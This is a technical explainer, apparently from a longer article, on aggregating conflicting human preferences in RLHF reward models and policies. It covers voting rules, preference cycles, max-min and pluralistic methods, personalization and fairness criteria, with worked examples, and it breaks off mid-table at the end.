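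Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, reproduced the effect with a small language model, Gemma 2 2B. They simulated a population in which two of every five people rank red > green > blue and the other three rank blue > red > green, and drew 2,048 comparisons from it. Blue is the majority's first choice, but red has the highest Borda count, and the trained policy answered "red" almost every time. When the researchers removed green, the policy switched to "blue".

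### Preference cycles

In the example with A, B and C, a score could at least agree with the majority on every pair by ranking A above B and B above C, but sometimes no score can. Suppose one third of annotators rank A > B > C, one third B > C > A, and one third C > A > B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. To match these majorities, a score r would need r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible. This is called a preference cycle, or Condorcet cycle, and it can arise even when each annotator's preferences are consistent.

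*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that, if there are no ties, a score can agree with every majority preference between two responses exactly when those preferences contain no cycle. It also shows that among the responses in any longer cycle, some three form a cycle themselves, so an auditor only has to check triples.

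A Bradley-Terry model needs more than the absence of cycles. Its predicted log-odds are differences between rewards, so around any three responses they must add up to zero:

[r(A) − r(B)] + [r(B) − r(C)] + [r(C) − r(A)] = 0

In the cycle, each two-thirds majority has log-odds of log 2, and these sum to 3 log 2, or about 2.08. The model fits best when it gives all three responses the same reward, and its loss per comparison is then 0.057 above the lowest possible value. The 55/45 example has no cycle, yet its excess loss is 0.11, about twice as large, so checking for cycles is a poor test of whether a Bradley-Terry model fits.

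Liu and colleagues repeatedly divided a population at random among the six possible rankings of three responses, and about 6% of the divisions produced a cycle. They also prove that with at least three labelers, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. They take this as evidence that reward models cannot fully capture human preferences.

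The theorem supports a weaker conclusion. It concerns whether any cycle exists among all the responses, but a reward model that gets a few triples wrong may still be useful. The theorem also assumes that each labeler ranks responses by picking them at random one after another, with probability proportional to a fixed weight for each response. Across the whole population, the share of labelers who prefer response i to response j is then λᵢ/(λᵢ + λⱼ), where λᵢ is the weight of response i. This is a Bradley-Terry model, which a score fits perfectly, so the cycles come from asking only a few labelers.

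Lasting cycles require at least three different rankings among people. If two groups of unequal size each have one fixed ranking, every majority preference matches the larger group's ranking, so no cycle can arise. But two groups are enough for Bradley-Terry training to produce a ranking that contradicts a majority, as in the 55/45 example.

### Does a richer representation make the conflict worse?

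A real reward model doesn't store a separate reward for each response. It first turns the prompt and response into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and then computes the reward from the embedding. Two responses with the same embedding must get the same reward. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, use this to divide the excess loss, meaning the loss above that of a perfect predictor of the pooled preferences, into two parts:

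excess loss = E[KL(p ‖ p̃)] + E[KL(p̃ ‖ σ(difference in reward))]

Here p is the actual share of people who prefer one response to the other, and p̃ is the average of p over pairs with the same embedding. The first term is the embedding loss, the information lost when different responses have the same embedding. The second is the agreement cost, which arises when no score fits the preferences that the embedding does distinguish.

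In their example, two thirds of annotators prefer the first response to the second, two thirds prefer the second to the third, and two thirds prefer the third to the first. The responses have the features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), respectively. If an embedding keeps only the first feature, the reward model must give the first and third responses the same reward, even though two thirds of annotators prefer the third. An embedding that keeps both features distinguishes all three responses, but no set of scores can match all three majority preferences because they form a cycle.

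Dong and colleagues conclude that a richer embedding reduces the embedding loss but can increase the agreement cost, so the smallest and largest embeddings may both be suboptimal. They tested this on synthetic preferences and three real datasets: ratings of jokes (Jester), rankings of sushi, and judgments of chatbot dialogues (MT-Bench). As the embedding grew, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose, and their total was often lowest at an intermediate size.

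The decomposition is exact, but it doesn't explain that last result. In the three-response example, the total is about 0.038 with either embedding. Keeping both numbers only moves the whole excess from the embedding loss to the agreement cost. More generally, if a richer embedding contains all the information in a poorer one, a reward model can ignore the extra information and reproduce its old rewards, so the lowest achievable total can't rise. The rise in the measured total must therefore come from how the researchers obtained the rewards. For methods that train a policy directly on preferences, for instance, they evaluated a fixed policy instead of fitting a new one for each embedding.

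In practice, a larger embedding can still do harm by fitting noise in a small dataset, which developers can detect by measuring the loss on held-out comparisons. The decomposition is more useful for diagnosing the source of excess loss. If most of that loss is agreement cost, a larger network won't remove it, and the developer has to decide how to handle disagreement.

### Axioms that standard training violates

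Restricting the reward model can also break properties that the Borda count has. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study rewards that are a weighted sum of fixed features, as when developers train only the last layer of a network. They test two axioms:

- **Pareto optimality:** if every annotator prefers one response to another, it gets the higher reward. This is Arrow's unanimity condition.
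- **Pairwise majority consistency:** if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and the reward model is able to produce that ranking, training returns it.

They prove that Bradley-Terry training can violate both Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency, as can training with a broad class of convex losses. The Borda count already fails pairwise majority consistency, as the 55/45 example shows, but it satisfies Pareto optimality. The Pareto violation comes from the restriction to weighted sums.

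In the counterexample, every annotator prefers response c′ to response c, but the two have almost identical features. Other pairs differ much more, and annotators disagree about those. Since one set of weights determines all the rewards, training produces weights that best fit the pairs with large differences. Those weights give c′ a slightly lower reward than c. Correcting the order would barely reduce the loss on that pair and would increase the loss on the others.

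Ge and colleagues present this as a theoretical result. It shows that failures of Pareto optimality can occur, but not that they are common. The violation they construct is also between nearly identical responses, so it does little damage. Halpern and colleagues report that Hollender and Kraiczy extended the result to richer classes of reward models.

### The reply from single labels

*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) argues that standard training works so well despite these defects because developers usually pay only one person to label each comparison. The recorded share of labelers who prefer a given response in a comparison is then always 0% or 100%, and a response's Borda score is the fraction of its comparisons that it won. If one response won all its comparisons, it gets the highest reward. If the recorded choices form a consistent ranking, training recovers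 that ranking. Under the single-label assumption, standard training satisfies pairwise majority consistency and Condorcet consistency, which requires any response that beats every other by majority vote to rank first. Pareto optimality can still fail, because the recorded choices may form a cycle.

The proof is sound, but the "majority" for each pair is a single person. Suppose a different, randomly chosen annotator from the 55/45 population labels each of the three pairs. A wins both of its comparisons with probability 0.55 × 0.55, or about 30%. B wins both of its comparisons 45% of the time, and the labels form a cycle in the remaining 25% of cases. A is the population's majority choice, yet it gets the highest reward less often than B. If one annotator labels all three pairs, A's chance of winning both of its comparisons rises to 55%.

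A reward model also learns from many prompts. If it treats a thousand similar prompts alike, and each has one label, those labels add up to shares of 55%, 55% and 100%, and training again ranks by Borda count. The guarantee therefore covers only the reward model's fit to the recorded labels, not the larger group of people the annotators came from.

### Other losses, other voting rules

Developers who want to follow majorities can collect several labels per pair and replace them with the majority's choice before training. Xiao and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry training then implements the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many others they beat in a majority vote. In the 55/45 example, A beats both other responses, B beats one and C beats none, so A comes first.

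Training on majority labels restores pairwise majority consistency and Condorcet consistency, but a majority of 51% then counts as much as a majority of 99%, and the reward model no longer predicts how many people prefer a response. With a restricted reward model, majority labels also don't guarantee Pareto optimality. Ge and colleagues prove that, when rewards are weighted sums of features, no rule that uses only the direction of each majority can guarantee it. They construct a variant of the Copeland rule that satisfies both Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency. It fills the ranking from the top, at each step choosing the response with the most majority wins among those that the reward model can place there without violating a unanimous preference. The procedure solves a series of small optimization problems over a fixed list of responses, so it can't directly replace a training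 loss.

Another classical method, the Kemeny rule, chooses the ranking with the fewest disagreements between it and the voters, counted pair by pair. For 100 annotators in the 55/45 example, A > B > C conflicts with 90 of their pairwise preferences, B > A > C with 100, and B > C > A with 110. An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, turn this count into a loss that gradient descent can reduce:

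loss = σ(−(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)) / τ)

As τ approaches zero, the loss becomes 1 for a comparison the model orders wrongly and 0 for one it orders correctly. Unlike the Bradley-Terry loss, it never exceeds 1, so a few confidently wrong predictions can't outweigh many correct ones.

| Voting rule | Training that implements it | Ranking in the 55/45 example |
|---|---|---|
| Borda | Bradley-Terry loss on every label | B > A > C |
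| Copeland | Bradley-Terry loss on each pair's majority choice | A > B > C |
| Kemeny | Smoothed count of wrongly ordered comparisons | A > B > C |

An and colleagues also propose a smooth loss for the Copeland rule, but they prove only that it orders a pair as the majority does when that pair is considered alone. As their smooth function approaches a step, this loss also becomes a count of wrongly ordered comparisons, which is Kemeny's criterion, plus a small penalty on large rewards. They tested both losses only on synthetic preferences among five to nine options, fitting a separate reward for each option. In those tests, the Kemeny loss came much closer to the Kemeny ranking than Bradley-Terry training did.

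Arrow's theorem applies to all of these rules. The Copeland and Kemeny rules also violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives, and in a symmetric cycle of three, they can't rank the responses without an arbitrary tie-break. The choice of rule affects who gets their way when annotators disagree. In the example, the Borda count orders A and B as the 45% prefer, while the other two rules order them as the 55% prefer.

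### From the pooled reward to the policy

The ranking is only part of what the policy learns from, because reinforcement learning also uses the size of the reward differences. As in the discussion of FARO, the optimal policy is proportional to π_ref · exp(r/β), where π_ref is the reference model. This follows from rewriting the standard objective for each prompt as

β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*), where π*(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

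Here π is the policy, and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities in π* add up to 1. Only the second term depends on the policy, and it is largest when π equals π*.

Suppose the reference model gives two responses equally often and 60% of annotators prefer the first. A calibrated reward model scores the first response log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, higher than the second. The policy's odds of giving the first response are (0.6/0.4)^(1/β). At β = 1, the policy gives the first response 60% of the time, matching the share of annotators who prefer it. At β = 0.1, the odds are 1.5^10, or about 58 to 1, so the policy gives it about 98% of the time.

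| β | 51% prefer the first response | 60% prefer it | 90% prefer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 60% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 52% | 69% | 98.8% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 98.3% | over 99.9% |

*How often the optimal policy gives the first response*

Every row of the table uses the same reward model, which predicts the annotators' choices perfectly, so a calibrated reward doesn't ensure a proportionate policy. Developers usually set β to control how far the policy may move from the reference model, but β also determines how often the policy gives the minority's preferred response.

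Setting β to 1 is not a general solution either, because the result also depends on the reference model, as in FARO's transfer theorem. If the reference model gives the first response 20% of the time, the optimal policy at β = 1 gives it 27% of the time, although 60% of annotators prefer it. Best-of-N sampling has no β, but it amplifies majorities even more. With ten samples and equal starting probabilities, the system returns the minority's response only if all ten samples are that response, which happens about once in 1,000 prompts whether the majority is 51% or 90%.

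Researchers call this narrowing preference collapse, and it compounds the effects of pooling. In the 55/45 example with equal starting probabilities, the optimal policy at β = 1 answers A 33%, B 55% and C 12% of the time. At β = 0.1, it answers B 99.5% of the time, although most annotators prefer A. Xiao and colleagues suggest a different target, which they approximate by the share of annotators who rank each response first: 55% for A, 45% for B and 0% for C in this example.

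Noise can decide the outcome when preferences form a cycle. Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained Gemma on a symmetric cycle of preferences over the three colors, so no color should have received a higher reward than the others. The trained policy still gave green every time. With 2,048 comparisons, sampling error alone would typically create a reward difference of about 0.06 between two colors. At β = 0.01, that difference turns even starting odds into odds of about 400 to 1.

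They compared this with a policy trained toward a maximal lottery, a distribution over responses that no other distribution beats in a majority comparison. Such a policy can be trained without a reward model by comparing its responses with each other, as in a family of methods called Nash learning from human feedback. In the cycle, this policy gave each color about a third of the time. With the population split two-fifths to three-fifths, it answered "blue" whether or not green was an option. Maura-Rivero and colleagues cite a proof that maximal lotteries are the only probabilistic rule that satisfies versions of Arrow's conditions adapted to random choice.

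However, a maximal lottery doesn't always protect minorities. If one response beats every other by majority vote, the lottery gives it all the probability. A 60/40 split between two responses therefore becomes 100/0, which is more lopsided than the reward-based policy's split at β = 0.1. Liu and colleagues argue that such a winner is unlikely when there are many responses, but their proof again assumes that labelers draw their rankings at random.

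A proportionate policy can give fewer users the response they prefer than a policy that always follows the majority. If 60% of users prefer the first of two responses, a policy that gives it 60% of the time and the other 40% of the time matches a user's preference 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. Always giving the first response does so 60% of the time. On a factual question, answering in proportion to opinion would also mean giving some users an answer that the developer knows to be wrong.

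Pooled comparisons don't show whether a minority exists. A 60/40 split could mean that 60% of annotators firmly prefer one response and 40% firmly prefer the other. It could also mean that every annotator is nearly indifferent and picks the first response 60% of the time. In both cases the reward difference is 0.41, and at β = 0.1 the policy gives the first response 98% of the time. Nobody loses much if all the annotators are nearly indifferent, but if they are firmly divided, 40% of them almost never get the response they want. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that one comparison per annotator can't distinguish such cases, while two per annotator can be enough under mild structural conditions. Developers can use these repeated comparisons only if they record which labels came from the same person.

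## Using several reward models instead of one

If developers record who made each choice, they can train a separate reward model for each annotator group. In the earlier example, where 80% of group A and 20% of group B prefer the first response in a pair, the two models can predict 0.8 and 0.2. Each is then calibrated for its own group. This removes the excess error from sharing a score, although each model still pools the preferences of people within its group.

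The two models also rank responses differently, and a policy with no information about who is asking has to produce one response for everyone. Using two models moves the conflict between the groups from how to score a response to which reward the policy should optimize.

### A lower bound for a single reward

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, put a number on what a group loses when it shares a reward. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features of the prompt and response. Pooled training finds one vector of weights φ for everybody, while the preferences of group u correspond to its own vector φ_u. They prove that

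‖φ − φ_u‖ ≥ ε(1 − η) / (4D)

Here η is the group's share of the labels and D is the maximum length of a feature vector. With two groups, ε is the total variation distance between their preferences, which for a single pair is the difference between the shares of each group that choose the first response. With more groups, ε measures how much further group u is from some reference group than any other group is, and the bound applies only if ε is positive.

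If group A supplies 80% of the labels in the example, ε is 0.6 and 1 − η is 0.8 for group B. Their product, 0.48, is the distance between the pooled prediction of 0.68 and group B's true share of 0.20. Bradley-Terry probabilities change gradually with the weights, so a probability gap of 0.48 requires a gap in the weights too. With D = 1, the bound implies a weight gap of at least 0.12. The true gap is at least 1.07, so the bound is loose.

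A second theorem extends this to the policy. The alignment gap is how much worse group B does under the pooled policy than under the best policy for group B alone, measured by group B's reward minus the KL penalty. In the theorem as stated, this gap is at least a constant times ε(1 − η)/β². But the proof sketch squares the difference in rewards, which would give ε²(1 − η)² instead, a much weaker bound for groups that differ only slightly.

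Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result for a single reward. It rules out a pooled policy that is ideal for every group, but any other common policy, including the one they propose, also cannot be ideal for every group when the groups' best policies differ.

### Finding the groups and training for the worst-off

Their method, MaxMin-RLHF, first sorts annotators into groups with a version of the expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm:

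1. Start with a fixed number of reward models.
2. Assign each annotator to the model that gives the highest probability to all of that annotator's choices together.
3. Retrain each model on the choices of its own annotators.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the assignments settle.

The developer has to choose the number of groups and know which choices came from the same person. If one model gives each of an annotator's choices a probability of 0.7 and another gives each 0.5, ten choices favour the first model by about 29 to 1, but a single choice favours it by only 1.4 to 1.

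The policy then maximizes the average reward of whichever group is worst off:

maximize over policies: min over groups u of E[r_u(x, y)] − β · KL(policy ‖ reference model)

At each step, training finds the group with the lowest average reward under the current policy and updates the policy toward that group's reward.

In a small test with GPT-2, 80% of simulated annotators preferred positive film reviews and 20% preferred short ones. Training on a single reward produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. This is an easy case, since a short, positive review satisfies both groups.

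The larger tests used GPT-4 to simulate annotators with conflicting preferences. The EM algorithm sorted all the annotators into the correct groups after four rounds. The table shows results for one of three pairs of groups. The win rate is how often GPT-4, judging by a group's preferences, favoured the trained policy over the original model, Tulu2-7B.

| Training | Reward model accuracy, majority / minority | Policy win rate, majority / minority |
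|---|---|---|
| One reward, groups 1:1 | 66.8% / 70.4% | 56.0% / 52.0% |
| One reward, 2:1 | 72.8% / 48.8% | 57.8% / 44.0% |
| One reward, 6:1 | 72.4% / 45.2% | 54.8% / 48.0% |
| One reward, 10:1 | 71.6% / 42.0% | 55.1% / 45.1% |
| Two rewards, worst-group objective | | 57.5% / 60.0% |

The single reward model loses most of its accuracy for the minority at a ratio of only 2:1. The advantage of the worst-group objective is less certain, because the test had only 50 prompts, which gives each win rate a standard error of about 7 points. The EM experiments also began with evenly divided annotators, so the fairest comparison is with the 1:1 row. Averaged over the three pairs, the second group's win rate was 45% with a single reward at 10:1, 53% with a single reward at 1:1, and 57% with MaxMin-RLHF. Balancing the data alone would therefore account for nearly two thirds of the improvement.

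### When the minority supplies few labels

A separate reward model learns only from its own group's choices, which is a problem for small groups. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026) repeated the film review experiment with minorities of 1% to 20%. MaxMin-RLHF served smaller minorities worse and approached parity only when the minority share was roughly 20%. The worst-group objective was appropriate, but it relied on an inaccurate estimate of what the minority wanted.

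Their remedy is to let the groups share part of the reward model. The weights for group u become

θ_u = B · w_u

where the columns of the matrix B represent a small number of traits, such as brevity or correctness, and w_u describes how much group u cares about each. Everyone's choices help to estimate B, so the group's own choices only have to determine w_u. In a neural network, B is a shared layer, and each group has one output neuron on top of it.

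According to their analysis, the error of a separate reward model shrinks with the square root of the group's own number of comparisons, while the error of SharedRep-RLHF shrinks with the square root of the total. If a 1% minority supplies 100 of 10,000 comparisons, these square roots differ by a factor of ten. But the second rate can't hold for arbitrarily small groups, because if a group supplied no comparisons, nothing would determine its w_u, no matter how many the others supplied.

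Mukherjee and colleagues assume the developer knows which group each person belongs to. In their film review test, the majority wanted short reviews, while the minority gave positive sentiment 70% of the weight and brevity 30%. On grade-school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset, the majority mostly wanted brief solutions, while the minority mostly wanted solutions that proceed by guiding questions. The table gives the minority's average score. Policies trained on the true rewards scored 0.81 on reviews and 0.41 on maths.

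| Minority share | Reviews: MaxMin | Reviews: SharedRep | Maths: MaxMin | Maths: SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Sharing helped at every minority size on the reviews, but on the maths problems it helped only up to 10%. Above that, separate reward models did better, perhaps because the minority had enough data of its own and the shared traits restricted what its model could express. MaxMin-RLHF also did worse on the maths problems with a 5% minority than with a 1% minority, which suggests large differences between training runs.

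*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) tests a variant that keeps separate reward models but drops the worst-group objective. It simulates 60 raters who made 971 comparisons. Twenty raters preferred concise answers, twenty detailed ones and twenty technical ones. The method, preference-aware RLHF, describes each rater by the average text embedding and length of the responses they preferred, sorts the raters into three clusters, and trains a simple reward model for each cluster. Accuracy rose from 46.9% with one reward model to 67.9% with three, and the accuracy gap between the best-fit and worst-fit groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points.

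The single reward model is a weak baseline, since random guessing would have been right 50% of the time. Gopinadh and colleagues attribute its failure to a majority dominating two minorities, but all three groups were the same size, so the low accuracy must come from conflicting preferences or a poor model. The narrower gap is also uncertain, because a quarter of the raters provides only about 80 test comparisons per group, for a standard error of about 5 points. The experiment shows that separate models can predict conflicting choices better, but it did not train a policy, so it does not show what to do with them.

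### Three objectives on one example

Suppose a chatbot can write a long, medium or short summary, and we know how much each is worth to two groups of users.

| | Long | Medium | Short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (70% of users) | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Group B (30% of users) | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The policy can't vary its output by group, and for simplicity there is no KL penalty. The average objective maximizes the mean value over all users. The worst-group objective maximizes the lower of the two groups' mean values. A population-proportional policy gives each summary with probability equal to the share of users who rank it first.

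| Objective | Policy | Value to group A | Value to group B | Average over users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Always long | 4.0 | 0.0 | 2.80 |
| Worst group | 80% medium, 20% short | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.40 |
| Proportional | 70% long, 30% short | 2.8 | 1.2 | 2.32 |

The average objective gives group B nothing, although long summaries beat medium ones by only 2.8 to 2.7. The worst-group objective ignores group sizes, so it would choose the same policy if group B were 1% of users. Here it is equivalent to an average that weights group A at 40% and group B at 60%, which makes medium and short summaries tie for first place. With a KL penalty, a developer who knew the right weights could get exactly the max-min policy by training on the single weighted reward, but finding those weights requires several reward models.

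The proportional policy is worse for both groups than always writing medium summaries, which would be worth 3 to group A and 2 to group B. The proportional policy never writes them because it is based only on first choices, and nobody's first choice is medium.

The worst-group objective has a further problem when the values come from comparisons, because comparisons determine each group's reward only up to a constant. Adding 2 to every value in group B's row changes nobody's choice between two summaries, and it doesn't change the average or the proportional policy. But the worst-group policy changes to 67% medium and 33% long, because group B now appears better off. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under mild conditions, weighted sums are the only ways of combining the groups' rewards that never depend on those constants,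 which excludes the worst-group (max-min) objective.

Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge the ambiguity and rely on the linear form of their rewards to remove it. That makes the objective well defined, but who counts as worst off then depends partly on a modelling convention. A developer could instead measure how much each group gains over the reference model, since the constant cancels in the difference, and treat the group that training has helped least as the worst off.

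Adding a constant to a group's rewards doesn't change which option the average objective favors, but changing their scale can. Bradley-Terry training estimates larger reward differences for people who choose more consistently. If group B's choices were consistent enough to double its estimated rewards, medium summaries would win 3.3 to 2.8. The average objective therefore gives more weight to people who choose consistently, as if consistency measured how much they care.

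### What anonymous comparisons cannot reveal

All three objectives need information about groups, and pooled comparisons may not contain it. Suppose every user always chooses the summary they value more. Group A then ranks long > medium > short, and group B ranks them the other way round. Now consider a second population:

- 40% rank long > medium > short
- 30% rank medium > long > short
- 30% rank short > long > medium

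In both populations, 70% prefer long to medium, 70% prefer long to short, and 70% prefer medium to short. Anonymous pairwise comparisons therefore can't distinguish the two populations, however many are collected, even though 30% of the second population rank medium first and nobody in the first does. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar example to prove that no method based on pair frequencies can always produce the exact proportional policy.

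One proposed method is a cautious approximation. It compares each response with every alternative in turn and takes the smallest share of people who prefer it, which is an upper limit on the share who rank it first. The limits here are 0.7 for the long summary, 0.3 for the medium and 0.3 for the short, and dividing each by their sum gives a policy of 54%, 23% and 23%. In either population, each summary then appears at least 77% as often as exact proportionality requires. The method also stops a group with a share w of the population from raising the probability of its favourite response above (1 + w)/2 by misreporting its preferences. For a group of 30%, that maximum is 65%.

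Proportionality conflicts with majority rule, which gives the smaller side of a two-way split nothing. Kim and colleagues add a parameter that moves the policy gradually between the two. They tested it on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. At the most proportional setting, the policy beat a random choice of film 60% of the time and recommended every film at least 49% as often as proportionality requires. At the setting closest to majority rule, it beat a random choice 78% of the time but never recommended some people's favourites. Standard RLHF gave almost the same result as that setting.

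The average reward can't be recovered from anonymous data either. Suppose two equally large types of people compare a response with an alternative. If two thirds of each type prefer the response, its average reward advantage is 0.69. If 97% of one type and 37% of the other prefer it, the pooled share is still two thirds, but the average advantage is 1.41. Shirali and colleagues prove that without information about annotators, no algorithm can reliably learn even how responses rank by average reward. An approximate correction is possible if we know which two comparisons came from the same person.

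There are limits even when every type of person labels every comparison. Shirali and colleagues study direct alignment, which trains the policy on preferences without a separate reward model. They look for a consistent loss, one that leads to the best policy for the average reward with enough data. One such loss uses only the comparisons on which all types agree. If types label independently, the odds that a unanimous label favours the first response are the product of the types' individual odds. The logarithm of that product is the sum of the types' reward differences, which equals the average difference multiplied by the number of types.

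They then prove that with more than three types and Bradley-Terry preferences, every consistent loss must ignore the comparisons on which types disagree. The theorem covers losses that are sums over comparisons and depend on the responses only through their probabilities under the policy and the reference model.

Such a loss can discard most of the data. If each of four types prefers the first response with probability 0.7, they are unanimous 25% of the time. If two types prefer it with probability 0.9 and two with probability 0.1, they are unanimous less than 2% of the time, so the loss discards the most data where the types differ most. Training a reward model for each type and averaging the rewards avoids this, because each model can learn from all of its type's choices. Shirali and colleagues note that this requires more training and storage.

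### Ensembles that match the annotators' split

Another response to missing identities is to give up on finding the real groups and only reproduce how annotators split. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, propose an ensemble of reward functions r₁, …, r_k with weights α₁, …, α_k that add up to 1. Each function votes for the response it scores higher, so the ensemble's predicted share for y₁ over y₂ is

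p̂(x, y₁, y₂) = Σ αⱼ · 1{rⱼ(x, y₁) > rⱼ(x, y₂)}

The ensemble is ε-pairwise calibrated if the average squared difference between p̂ and the actual share of annotators is at most ε. In the summary example, an ensemble is perfectly calibrated if it gives weight 0.7 to a function that ranks long > medium > short and weight 0.3 to one that ranks them in reverse. A developer can train a policy for each function. The system can then show users several answers, let them pick a policy, or choose a policy at random according to the weights.

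For any m responses to a prompt, there is a perfectly calibrated ensemble with at most on the order of m² reward functions. Halpern and colleagues prove that finding one is NP-hard, even if the developer knows every share exactly. This is because an efficient method could be used to test whether a given table of shares could come from any population of rankings, which is itself NP-hard.

Approximate calibration requires far fewer functions. An ensemble of size O(1/ε) is provably always enough, however many annotators and prompts there are. A sampling argument shows why. If we pick k annotators at random and use their own reward functions, the share of them who prefer y₁ has a variance of at most 1/(4k). Some choice of k annotators must do at least as well as the average, so 25 functions can achieve a mean squared error of 0.01, or a typical error of 10 percentage points. This proves that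 such an ensemble exists but doesn't construct it, since nobody observes the annotators' full reward functions.

A calibrated ensemble might contain a function with extreme views. Halpern and colleagues therefore measure how often each function disagrees with a random annotator on a random comparison. For an ensemble with error ε and a chosen factor b of at least 2, a function is an outlier if its disagreement rate exceeds

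b × (the lowest possible rate) + (b + 1)√ε

Outliers have a total weight of at most 1/(b − 1), and removing them leaves an error of at most (√ε + 1/(b − 1))².

Removing outliers with a strict setting of b can eliminate a minority's reward function altogether. In the summary example, the majority's function disagrees with a random annotator 30% of the time, and the minority's 70% of the time. With b = 2 and a perfectly calibrated ensemble, the minority's function counts as an outlier and is removed, although it represents 30% of users. Only the majority's ranking remains, and the theorem then guarantees only that the squared error is at most 1, which is always true. With b = 5, the minority's function stays.

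Halpern and colleagues build ensembles in practice by training one reward model on the observed shares, training the next on the remaining errors, readjusting the weights, and repeating. They tested ensembles of up to eight models based on Llama 3 8B on four datasets. On held-out prompts, ensembles of two to four models had a lower calibration error than the best possible single reward, and improvements tapered off at around six models. The models in an ensemble also ranked responses differently from one another, though they differed less on a dataset of Reddit summaries.

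The single reward in this comparison is at a disadvantage because it has to predict 0% or 100% on every pair. Its lowest possible squared error on a 70/30 split is 0.3² = 0.09, whereas an ordinary Bradley-Terry model can predict 70% and have no error on that pair. Even a constant prediction of 50% has a lower average squared error than siding with the majority on every pair if the average majority share is below 75%. The gap is 0.75 minus that share. In MultiPref, one of the four datasets, the share is 63%, so the constant's error would be about 0.12 lower. Two equally weighted reward models that disagree on every pair would produce this constant prediction. A better baseline would be the predicted probabilities of a single Bradley-Terry model trained on the same annotator shares.

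### Matching the split without fitting a group

Perfect pairwise calibration doesn't guarantee that any function in the ensemble fits a particular group. Suppose the real users are groups A and B, but the ensemble consists of the three rankings in the second population, with weights of 40%, 30% and 30%. This ensemble matches every pooled share exactly, but none of its functions has group B's ranking, short > medium > long. The closest one ranks short first but medium last. Another function, with 30% of the weight, ranks medium first, although no user does.

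The mismatch can be larger across prompts. If men and women split 70 to 30 in opposite directions on both jokes and medical answers, a function could side with the men on jokes and the women on medical answers without affecting the pooled shares. Halpern and colleagues accept this limitation and aim for any ensemble that matches the shares. To check whether some function fits women, a developer needs to know which choices women made.

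### Personalization

If the system can identify who is asking, it doesn't have to compromise between groups. In the summary example, giving long summaries to group A and short ones to group B is worth 4 to everyone, more than any common policy can offer. This is the main argument for personalization, and it is strongest for things like length or tone, where one user's answer doesn't affect anyone else.

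The benefit depends on identifying users correctly. If a wrong guess gives a user the other group's favourite, which is worth 0, personalization beats always writing medium summaries only if the system is right more than 75% of the time for group A and more than 50% of the time for group B. Demographic traits may not be reliable enough, because people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply, as Halpern and colleagues point out. Learning from each user's own choices avoids this problem but requires enough choices, and finer groups leave less data for each reward model. Using traits that groups share, as in SharedRep-RLHF, reduces the data needed.

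Personalization could also create echo chambers, in which a chatbot keeps confirming what its user already believes. Halpern and colleagues give this as one reason to keep ensembles small, so that users choose among a few broad viewpoints instead of each getting a tailored policy. Users can still choose the viewpoint they already hold, so a small ensemble limits tailoring more than it limits this kind of selection.

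Some decisions have to be the same for everyone, such as whether a platform deletes a post. Others affect third parties, like the authors in the earlier peer-review example. Shirali and colleagues add that a common policy may be preferable when a widely accepted standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste. If one group wants instructions for making a weapon and another doesn't, giving each group what it prefers would not protect the second group.

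## How to choose among the criteria

Developers who train several reward models instead of one still have to decide which fairness criteria to apply to the scores. The theorems show which criteria conflict, but not which one to give up. That choice depends on why each criterion matters morally and on how people use the scores.

### The case for each criterion

Defenders of calibration argue that a score should mean the same thing for everyone, so that people who use it have no reason to interpret it differently for men and women.

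Separation concerns who bears the mistakes. Two people who post equally harmless comments seem to deserve the same chance of having them published, regardless of what other members of their groups post. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, both sides in the COMPAS dispute can appeal to the principle of treating like cases alike. They disagree about whether cases are alike when they have the same outcome or when they have the same score.

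Independence is most useful when the labels are suspect. Suppose annotators call 30% of harmless comments in one dialect toxic, but only 10% of the same comments in standard English. A model that reproduces every label makes no errors when measured against those labels, so it satisfies both sufficiency and separation. It violates independence, however, because the rates at which it calls comments toxic differ by 20 points. But if the labels are correct and base rates differ, even a perfect predictor violates independence. Using independence therefore requires a reason to expect equal rates, which in this example is that the comments are the same in both groups.

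### Hedden's coins

The best-known argument against most of these criteria comes from the philosopher Brian Hedden's *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021). Hedden imagines people who each receive a random coin and are then randomly assigned to one of two rooms. Each coin is labeled with its true chance of landing heads. An algorithm uses this chance as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5.

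| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
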